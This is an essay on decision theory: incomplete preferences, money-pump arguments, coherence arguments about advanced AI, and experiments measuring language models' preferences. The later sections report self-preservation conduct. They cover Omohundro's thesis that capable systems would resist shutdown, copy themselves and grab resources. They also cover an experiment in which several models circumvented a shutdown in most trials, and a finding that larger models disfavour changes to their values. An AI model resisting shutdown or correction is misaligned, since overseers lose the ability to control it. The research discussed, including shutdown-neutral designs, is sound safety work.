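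Von Neumann and Morgenstern also doubted the completeness axiom in 1944. They remarked that a theory without it would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not work it out. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept a single utility function but weakened the requirement on it. If a person prefers one lottery to another, the function must give the preferred one a higher expected utility, but it may rank lotteries the person cannot compare either way. In 1964 he published a correction to one theorem that was false as first stated. A lasting drawback is that the function ranks every pair of lotteries, so an economist who has only the function cannot tell which rankings reflect the person's preferences.

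### Law or the clarinet

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known example of such a case in 1986. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinetist, and neither seems better. The two don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly better legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), Duncan Luce had published a version of this small-improvement argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

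A person has a preferential gap between two options if she neither prefers one of them nor is indifferent between them. If Rosa is indifferent between two law firms, an extra $1,000 from one of them will make her prefer it. If she has a gap between a career in law and one as a clarinetist, adding $1,000 to either won't give her a preference. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), includes this insensitivity in his definition of a gap, because otherwise nothing a person did would distinguish a gap from indifference. He also separates gaps from comparisons that Rosa has not yet made. She has a preference if she would reach one on comparing the options, just as a calculator can add two numbers whose sum it has never stored.

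Some philosophers, including John Broome, think that cases like Raz's are vague, so that "law is better" is neither true nor false. Ruth Chang thinks the careers are comparable through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par". This dispute mostly doesn't matter for a theory of choice, because on any of these views Rosa may still have no preference between the careers after a small raise in one of them.

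### Several utility functions at once

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, turned the 1944 remark into a theorem. They kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, and dropped completeness. They proved that preferences obey these axioms exactly when there is a set *U* of utility functions such that, for all lotteries *p* and *q*,

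*p* ≽ *q* if and only if E*ₚ*(*u*) ≥ E*_q*(*u*) for every *u* in *U*,

where E*ₚ*(*u*) is the expected utility of *p* calculated with the function *u*. One lottery beats another only if no function in the set objects. Where the functions disagree, the person has a gap. If the set contains a single function, the result is the old theorem again.

Suppose two functions describe Rosa, one giving more weight to pay and the other to art. Both assign 0 to having no job and 1 to her dream job.

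| | Law | Better-paid law | Clarinet | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-minded function | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Art-minded function | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Both functions put better-paid law above law, so she prefers it. They disagree about whether law is better than the clarinet, and they still disagree after the raise, as in Raz's example. Suppose she can also choose a gamble that gives the dream job with probability *t* and no job otherwise. Both functions value it at *t*. She prefers law if *t* is 0.4 or less and the gamble if *t* is 0.7 or more. Between those values, her preferences have a gap. Dana, who had complete preferences about her trips, was indifferent at exactly one such probability.

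Other sets of functions would describe Rosa's preferences equally well. An economist could rescale either function, or add their average to the set, since any option that scores higher on both functions also scores higher on their average. Manolo (2002), an early version of the paper that circulated under a pseudonym, includes a proof that sets describing the same preferences can differ in essentially no other ways. It also mentions that the theorem can be applied to a coalition whose members each have their own utility function, and which prefers a change only when no member loses by it.

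A coin toss between law and the clarinet averages 0.6 on both of Rosa's utility functions, so she prefers it to teaching, which scores 0.55. Yet she prefers neither law nor the clarinet to teaching. She would give up a teaching job for the toss knowing that she would not prefer either result to the job. This violates *negative dominance*, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. It takes the conflict as a reason to explore theories without independence, an axiom that Dubra and colleagues meant to keep.

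### Looking for gaps in people

If Rosa takes the law job, an observer cannot tell whether she prefers it, is indifferent, or does not rank the options but had to pick one. Experimenters need to give people a way to show that they do not rank the options.

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl tested for incomplete preferences in a 2019 experiment that Karni and Vierø describe. Subjects chose between a bet and a series of lotteries with the same prizes but different chances of winning, and each time they could take a 50:50 mixture of the two instead. A person with complete preferences who obeys the axioms should be indifferent between the bet and the lottery at one winning chance at most, and so should not choose the mixture repeatedly. Someone who does might like mixtures, but would then pay a little to keep one. About half the subjects chose the mixture several times and at least once refused to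 pay for it. That fits incomplete preferences, though it would also fit people who cannot feel the difference between a 45% chance and a 50% one.

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a design that lets subjects show when they are indifferent. They may pick several items from a menu, and anyone who picks every item gets one at random. Someone who is indifferent loses nothing by picking them all, and nobody else has a reason to.

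Older evidence is harder to interpret. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) recounts a 1988 study by Tversky and colleagues about two programs for controlling pollution at a beach. When 104 people were asked to choose between the programs, 48% picked one particular program. Another 170 people were asked to supply the figure that would make the programs equally good, and their answers implied that only 12% preferred that same program. Perhaps many of these people had no settled ranking, but the numbers would be the same if they had one and one of the two questions distorted it.

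*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that violations of completeness and transitivity occur together in its data. If so, a set of utility functions is the wrong model for the people who violate both, because any such set implies transitive preferences. Models that drop both axioms exist, but nobody had yet tested one against data.

### Paying for what one already had

The main argument that people should have complete preferences is a money pump. Suppose Rosa has an offer from a law firm but has no preference between law and the clarinet, and a few hundred dollars more or less for either would not give her one.

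1. A broker offers her a clarinet job in exchange for the law job. She does not prefer the law job, so she may accept.
2. The broker then offers to return the law job for a fee of $100. She does not prefer the clarinet job to the law job less $100, so she may accept again.

She has paid $100 for the job she started with, and she could have known about both offers from the beginning. But nothing forced her to accept either one. If she stops after the first swap, she has the clarinet job, which she does not consider worse, and the broker has made no money. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2015 that a theory of rational choice should not even permit a sequence of acts that leads to a foreseeable loss.

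Gustafsson thinks a careful person escapes this pump by refusing the first swap. Accepting it might leave Rosa with the law job less $100, and could not get her anything she prefers to the law job. He then constructs a pump that works on people because they are careful in this way. Rosa again holds the law job. She knows that the broker will make the following offers in order, stopping as soon as she accepts one, and that if she refuses them all she keeps the law job for free:

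1. Pay $100 and keep the law job.
2. Pay $200 and keep the law job.
3. Swap the law job for the clarinet job.
4. Swap the law job for the clarinet job and pay $100.

If Rosa reached the last offer, she would have a preferential gap between her options, so she might accept it. Refusing the free swap could therefore leave her with the clarinet job less $100, and could not get her anything she prefers to the clarinet job, so caution requires her to take the swap. This means that when the broker asks for $200, she is in effect choosing between the law job less $200 and the clarinet job. She has a gap here too, so she might pay. When he asks for $100 at the start, then, refusing might cost her $200 and could not get her anything she prefers to the law job less $100, so she pays the $100. Each step is required, and Gustafsson concludes that preferential gaps are irrational.

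The argument rests on two assumptions that a defender of preference gaps can dispute. The first is that only the options still open should guide a choice, which Machina denied in his example of the mother and the treat. The second is that Rosa should be cautious even if she is certain that she would refuse the last offer. Gustafsson defends this by arguing that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person later does. That may be right, but whether a choice is rational can depend on what she has good reason to expect she will do.

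### Remembering what one turned down

A simple rule gives Rosa such a reason. She may choose either option across a gap, but she never takes an option worse than one she has already turned down. One such rule is called Caprice, and in 2023 Sami Petersen proved that a related rule, applied to whole plans, protects agents with gaps from money pumps. In the simple pump, once Rosa has given up the law job, she will not take it back with $100 less. In the longer one, once she has refused a free swap for the clarinet job, she will not pay $100 for the same swap. She knows this in advance, so she has no reason to pay the broker to go away.

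This resembles McClennen's resolute choice, except that Rosa never acts against a preference. She uses the past only to decide between options that she does not rank, whereas Gail, who broke the independence axiom, could keep to her plan only by turning down $3,000 that she had come to prefer. Gustafsson grants that his argument against gaps would fail if rationality required people to keep to their plans in such cases, but he sees nothing irrational in departing from them. By the time the broker makes the last offer, the free clarinet job is gone, and regretting it is like regretting any other sunk cost.

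He may be right that departing from the rule would be no mistake at that moment. But then the money pump shows that a person with gaps in their preferences may lose money, while a person who in fact follows the rule never does. That is not enough to support the prediction that exploitation will eliminate such gaps in people or machines.

Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, proposes to remove the permission itself by a vote among all the complete rankings that fit the preferences a person does have. Rosa prefers better-paid law (A+) to law (A), so once the clarinet (B) is included, the possible rankings are A+ B A, B A+ A and A+ A B. Better-paid law comes first in two of the three, so she should take it. Nobody can money-pump a person who follows one fixed ranking. But the vote depends on which options are listed. If the list also includes two more clarinet jobs, each worse than the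 last, the original clarinet job comes first in six of the ten possible rankings.

### Concessions agreed in advance

Another challenge to gaps does not involve a broker. Suppose a lottery will assign Rosa a job. With probability 1/3 she will get the law job and a chance to swap it for the clarinet. With probability 2/3 she will get the teaching job and a chance to swap it for law. She has a gap in either case, so taken one at a time the swaps leave her free to do as she likes. If she chooses a plan before the lottery, she can compare these averages:

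| Plan | Pay-minded function | Art-minded function |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Accept both swaps | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Swap only for the clarinet | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Swap only for law | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Both functions rank accepting both swaps above refusing both, so she prefers to accept both. If she keeps what she has whenever she can't rank two options, she refuses both swaps and does worse according to both functions.

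John Wentworth and David Lorell made this point in 2023 by picturing an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee, with one member for each utility function and a veto for every member. The members gain by agreeing in advance to concede in some situations in return for concessions in others. In general, a plan maximizes some weighted average of the functions if no other plan, or random mixture of plans, does better on one function without doing worse on another. Accepting both swaps is the best plan if the function that favors pay gets a weight of 0.6 and the one that favors art gets 0.4. From then on Rosa behaves like someone with complete preferences who values law at 0.58, the clarinet at 0.62 and teaching at 0.55.

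Petersen answers that the agent's behavior after choosing a plan does not reveal a preference, because several plans were open to it at the start and next time it might adopt one that implies different weights. This seems correct as a claim about preferences. It is less comforting to anyone who has to live with the agent, because the plan determines what the agent does, and they may dislike that plan.

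### An AI with no preference about how long it runs

The dispute matters to AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to build preference gaps into AI systems. In 2024 he proved, under assumptions that include transitivity, that an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody shuts it down will try to stop people pressing the off button, and that an agent with the opposite preference will try to get them to press it. He proposes training an AI to have preferences between histories of the same length and a gap between any two of different lengths.

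Suppose an AI runs a shop. It will earn 10 if people shut it down after one day and 30 if they shut it down after three, and each is equally likely. For a cost of 1, it could tamper with the shutdown button and raise the chance of three days to 90%. Tampering would raise its average earnings from 20 to 27, so an AI that maximizes average earnings would tamper. Thornley's AI compares only histories of equal length. If it tampers, it earns 9 instead of 10 in a one-day history and 29 instead of 30 in a three-day one. Because tampering is worse at both lengths and the AI gives no weight to the better odds of a long run, it leaves the button alone.

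An AI that was indifferent between earning 10 in one day and 30 in three would have to prefer earning 31 in three days to 10 in one, and so would have a reason to interfere. If it had a gap between the two options instead, it would still have no preference after the small improvement, as in Rosa's case.

In 2025 Thornley proved that, with some further conditions, such an AI maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. This partly answers the committee objection. The AI may act as if it had a single utility function with fixed weights on the lengths, but tampering with the button does not change those weights. Whether training can produce an agent that behaves this way is a separate question.

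Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, published the same year. They trained small agents to collect coins on a grid, where stepping on a certain square makes the game longer. The reward for finishing at a given length shrinks if the agent has been choosing that length often, which pushes it to vary. They scored each agent on two measures, where P(*l*) is the probability that the agent's game has length *l*:

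Neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*)

Usefulness = Σ P(*l*) × (average coins at length *l*) / (most coins possible on average at length *l*)

With two possible game lengths, an agent that picks each half the time has the maximum neutrality of 1, and one that picks the longer game 90% of the time has a neutrality of about 0.47. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. Random choice could also come from indifference. The evidence for a gap is stronger if the agent still picks each length half the time when the longer game offers more coins, which is the small-improvement test on a grid.

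### What the gaps cost

Thorstad objects that these agents are less useful than their scores indicate. He compares them to a man who reasons that he will be richer if he does not pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and who forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Suppose the short game allows one coin and the long one two. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets two. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5, yet it has a perfect score for usefulness because it collects every coin available in whichever game it plays. If the long game held 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5, and its loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long game. Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from the average number of coins.

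The objection is correct about the measure. It matters most when a system has to keep itself running, like a robot that must recharge to finish a delivery. It matters less when people decide how long the system runs, because they can extend a profitable run themselves.

How much performance it is worth giving up depends on how often AI systems would resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the evidence for resistance is thin. In the most thorough test he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen 2025-generation models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind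 then found that clearer instructions ended the resistance in the three models they tested. Thorstad also points out that nothing harmful was at stake in the math problems, but this weakens the reassuring results as much as the alarming ones.

He sees more promise in AI systems that are unsure what people want, which would treat a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on might do harm. Gaps in people's own preferences also cause trouble here. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they cannot compare the two. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational to a system that learns from those choices, since the person may choose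 differently the next time. A system that is confident it knows what people want, and thinks them irrational, has less reason to defer to them. To handle shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues would give up continuity instead of completeness. An instruction to shut down would take absolute priority over the task, so no amount of success at the task could make up for disobeying it.

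## Coherence arguments about advanced AI, from 2008

Thornley's plan to build AI systems with preference gaps goes against an older prediction, that any sufficiently capable system will end up without them. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made that prediction in a short talk in Memphis in March 2008 and later posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Writers on AI safety call his reasoning the coherence argument. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets it out as premises, roughly as follows:

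1. If an agent breaks the axioms of expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Highly capable AI systems will not be open to such losses.
3. Highly capable AI systems will therefore act as if they maximized expected utility.

As an example of exploitation, Omohundro described a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Competition removes such flaws from people and animals only when a rival exploits them. He argued that a system that can rewrite its own software would look for every weakness a rival might exploit, and would fix each one unless the fix took too many resources.

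Omohundro then concluded that such a system would protect its utility function, because if someone turned a book-loving system into one that burns books, it would spend its future destroying what it now values. It would also resist people who tried to switch it off, and it would gather space, energy and matter, since having more of these helps with almost any goal. He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would, unless designed very carefully, try to stop people unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

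### What a hospital pays for a life

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, defended the first premise in a 2017 essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. One of his examples is a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines could have saved 29 more people by buying the machines instead. Leaving aside purchases too large for the remaining budget, an administrator who saves as many lives as possible must act as if a life had a fixed price, buying every option that saves lives more cheaply and refusing the rest.

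The reasoning also applies to an agent with more than one goal. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. She gave four apples for each orange she bought, but got only two apples for the first one she sold and three for the second. This could not have happened if she had traded at a consistent exchange rate.

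Yudkowsky presented these cases as glimpses of "a large family of coherence theorems", and said in a footnote that nothing in the essay was a proof. For the step to expected utility, he pointed to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he said he did not know how to demonstrate simply.

### Which theorem says so

In 2023 Thornley argued that none of the theorems people cite states the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem do not mention losses, so they give no reason to satisfy their axioms. Other theorems show that a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, but these theorems restrict the person's beliefs, not their preferences.

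Wald's theorem does concern avoidable losses. Roughly, it shows that if a rule for acting on observations does not maximize expected utility for any set of probabilities, another rule does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But the theorem assumes that the agent can already rank every result in every circumstance. This is completeness, the axiom that Thornley doubts.

The remaining arguments are money pumps, which are not theorems and rest on disputable assumptions. As the case of Rosa's two careers showed, an agent with preference gaps can avoid them by never taking an option worse than one it has turned down. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they also fail without it.

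One defender, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, complained that critics attack von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which the essay never mentions, when they should examine Wald's and Savage's. The complaint is a fair defense of Yudkowsky, but it does not answer Thornley, because Wald's and Savage's theorems also assume completeness. Yudkowsky ends with a more modest claim, recommending expected utility as a default guess about how a very capable system would look to people who cannot catch it wasting anything.

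Bales finds a simpler gap in the first premise, the lack of any money pump for continuity. Suppose a system will not accept any risk of some disaster, however small, for a better result. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of the disaster, and also to avoid a risk of one in a billion. The second payment looks foolish, but it lowers the system's risk of disaster, so it is not a sure loss. The shutdown design that Benavoli and colleagues propose breaks continuity in this way, and no known money pump works against it. Bales suspects, contrary to Thornley, that the money pump for completeness does work if the aim is only to model how a system behaves, but the argument as stated still fails at continuity.

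### The robot that twitches

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion is empty even if it is true. Katja Grace restates his argument in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written for the research group AI Impacts. A robot that lies on the ground and twitches maximizes expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history of the world. A similar function can be constructed for any behavior, so learning that a system maximizes expected utility does not rule out any behavior.

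The trick also protects people from money pumps. In a companion post on AI Impacts, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a traveler who paid to fly away and back. The traveler isn't worried, because she wanted the trip and not just the final location.

Defenders answer that the argument is no longer empty once someone specifies what counts as an outcome and a resource. For example, a biologist can check whether a bacterium with limited energy wastes any of it on the way to the food it needs. Shah accepts this for particular systems but objects to the abstract argument, which infers danger from a system's intelligence alone. Theorists who redescribed outcomes to reconcile Allais's choices with the independence axiom ran into the same problem.

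### Pressure without a guarantee

Grace defends a weaker claim, that inconsistent preferences create some pressure toward consistent ones. AI Impacts lists conditions under which this pressure would change a system. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, be motivated by that loss, and be able to alter its own preferences. Its developers could also make the change.

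Grace answers the twitching robot example by considering where becoming more consistent usually leads. Suppose a system will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. If it becomes consistent, it is likely to settle on about twelve, and much less likely to acquire a wish to ride a dolphin or a taste for one exact sequence of trades. A consistent system also wastes less effort. A company that rotates among three chief executives with different aims spends much of its energy undoing its own work, and would move faster under any one of them. Grace therefore expects systems that become more consistent to pursue recognizable goals more forcefully, but adds that the pressure to become consistent may often be too weak to matter.

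This seems the most defensible version of the argument. It no longer predicts that a capable system *will* maximize expected utility, and whether the pressure matters becomes an empirical question. Omohundro had already suggested this with his condition that repairs must not take too many resources.

### From consistency to danger

A robot can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory without having a standing reason to resist shutdown, as Omohundro's chess robot does. Suppose three robots all satisfy the axioms. The first robot's utility is the number of games it ever wins. If it expects to win ten thousand more, a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a shutdown is worth ten games to it, so it has a standing reason to resist. The second robot's utility depends only on the game in progress, so it has no reason to resist after checkmate. The third gets a utility of 1 for obeying requests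 to shut down and 0 for ignoring them, so it has a reason to comply.

Omohundro's conclusions depend on three further claims that do not follow from the axioms. The first is that training tends to produce utilities that concern the state of the world far beyond the current task. The second is that these utilities leave out things people care about, which Omohundro assumed when he said that a system gathering resources would not particularly care whom it hurt. The third is that the system has enough ability for resistance to look worthwhile. Bales similarly concludes that finding out what goals an AI system is likely to develop may matter more than modeling its decision procedure.

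### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how consistent language models' preferences are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models, 18 of them open-source, which of two events they would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They repeated each question in both orders to estimate the probability that a model would choose one event over the other.

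To turn these probabilities into utilities, they assumed that each event *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and that random variation with variance σ²(*x*) shifts it each time. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are ½, the model should choose the better event 84% of the time.

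The fit improved with scale, which the researchers measured by a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of groups of three events, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, even when they had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with a future election. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

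Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which someone had reversed their strong preferences, which fits Omohundro's claim that systems will protect their goals. But the larger the model, the more its utilities went against gaining power by force. They also stress that the first result does not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

Mazeika and colleagues treated decisive answers as a sign of complete preferences, but their test allowed only the answers A or B, so a model could not indicate that its preferences were incomplete.

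### Reasoning, and better options that lose

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of language models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering obeyed the axioms more often, while models that answered at once often failed basic checks. With reasoning switched on, a small model, Qwen3-4B, came close to maximizing its average winnings. Unlike most people, it hardly distorted probabilities and showed little loss aversion, but it nearly always avoided bets with unknown odds, as people do with Ellsberg's urn. Models never gambled when the prompt told them to feel mild fear, but emotional prompts reduced their compliance with the axioms only a little.

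In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models ever choose an option less often when it is made better. They took 100 of Mazeika's events and had a language model write three worse and three better variants of each, making a seven-step ladder. Each model then compared every step with 30 fixed events from outside the ladder, 20 times each. A consistent model should choose a higher step at least as often as a lower one. Across 16 model configurations, the share of ladder comparisons in which the choice rate never fell from one step to the next averaged 59.5%.

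| Share that never fell | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5 Hybrid, and GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Models that compared two steps directly picked the better one about 97% of the time, so the failures did not come from confusion about the ladders.

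The 59.5% is less bad than it sounds because a single dip among six steps counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a dip at about one step in twelve would produce that figure. A model can also pass by not reacting to improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, but its choices hardly changed as the options improved, and it showed a reliable upward trend in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest share of any model. The results still count against the claim that large models have one settled scale of value, since on such a scale improving an option would not reduce its votes.

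### One ranking or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examined the assumption that a model's choices reflect a single ranking plus noise. Seven open-weight models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, two factual (city populations and the half-lives of atoms) and two subjective (jokes and moral dilemmas). If a model had one ranking, with the same noise for every item, and chose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the wording and the order of the options were fixed.

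Mazeika's formula is looser because it allows some events to be noisier than others, so choices that fit it can break the 70% rule without being inconsistent. It cannot produce a true cycle, but Chawla and colleagues found such cycles. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, the model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

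Their explanation is an old one from voting theory. If a model draws on the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. The choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. Statistical models with several rankings often predicted new choices better than those with one, and the best-fitting number ranged from one to nearly five, depending on the model and task. Several rankings can't fully explain the inconsistency, since the best fit used only one ranking in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the choices there were inconsistent too.

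### Preferences that do not motivate

Omohundro's conclusions are about what systems do, while most of these experiments record answers to questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the two are connected. They fitted utilities for seven models over religions, animal species, countries and policies, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and promised that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promise.

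The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have written better, because entries written after they were told to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, with a clear gain in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. A system that valued the outcomes as its fitted utilities imply, and believed the offer, should have written better for the outcome it ranked higher. The models may not have taken the sponsor seriously, but they did not simply ignore its promises, because their writing got worse when it promised to fund something harmful.

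Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a clearer pattern in a narrower setting, where twelve models chose between investments described by average return and risk. The models' rankings had almost no cycles, and all the models were risk-averse, to degrees that varied by developer. But moving an option to another place on the list could change how much a model valued it, as could adding a third option that was plainly worse.

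These experiments support Grace's claim that there is pressure toward coherence better than Omohundro's claim about the end point. Reasoning usually makes choices more consistent, while the effect of model size depends on the test. The strongest models of December 2026 are newer than all the models tested, which include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so they may not share these failures.

### Training on the axioms

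Developers could train models to satisfy the axioms without waiting for such pressure. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes measuring how far a model's answers break the axioms and penalizing the violations in training. Andrews describes three penalties, which need no human labels because a computer can calculate them from the model's answers to invented problems.

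For beliefs, the penalty is the sure profit per ticket a bookmaker could make. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance. A bookmaker can sell it one ticket that pays $1 if it rains, for 60 cents, and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, for 50 cents. The bookmaker takes in $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. That is a profit of 5 cents per ticket, so the penalty is 0.05.

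The penalty for spending reflects how badly a model's purchases contradict each other. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on each of two days. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, it buys four apples and two pears. When the prices are reversed, it buys two apples and four pears. Each day it could have bought the other day's basket for $8, so its choices imply that each basket is better than the other. The contradiction disappears only if one ignores savings of up to 20%, so the penalty is 0.2.

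The third penalty applies to investments whose payoff depends on uncertain events. It is zero only if one set of probabilities and one risk-averse utility function for money could explain all the choices.

Andrews reports no training run, but training reduced inconsistent probabilities in earlier work that he reviews, so the idea is plausible. If developers adopted it, their models would fit expected utility partly because the developers had used the theory, a case of performativity. Consistent choices would then no longer be evidence that capability alone produces consistency.

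Passing all three tests would not show that a model's beliefs are true or its goals good. The tests do not penalize a model for giving rain a 1% chance every day in a rainy city, as long as it gives dry weather 99%, or for spending its whole budget on apples at any price. Some probabilities and some utility function fit such a model's choices, but Andrews warns that "both could be terrible". He also suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, so the same model could pass the tests once as a grocery shopper and again as a fund manager with unrelated aims.

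The aims have to come from somewhere else in training. Buchanan and Foster showed that this is possible on a small scale by fine-tuning an open-weight model until its investments closely matched whatever risk tolerance they had chosen. A penalty for violating the axioms would work equally well with any of those risk tolerances. By Grace's reasoning about the three chief executives, removing inconsistencies from a system that already had a harmful goal would help it pursue that goal with less waste.
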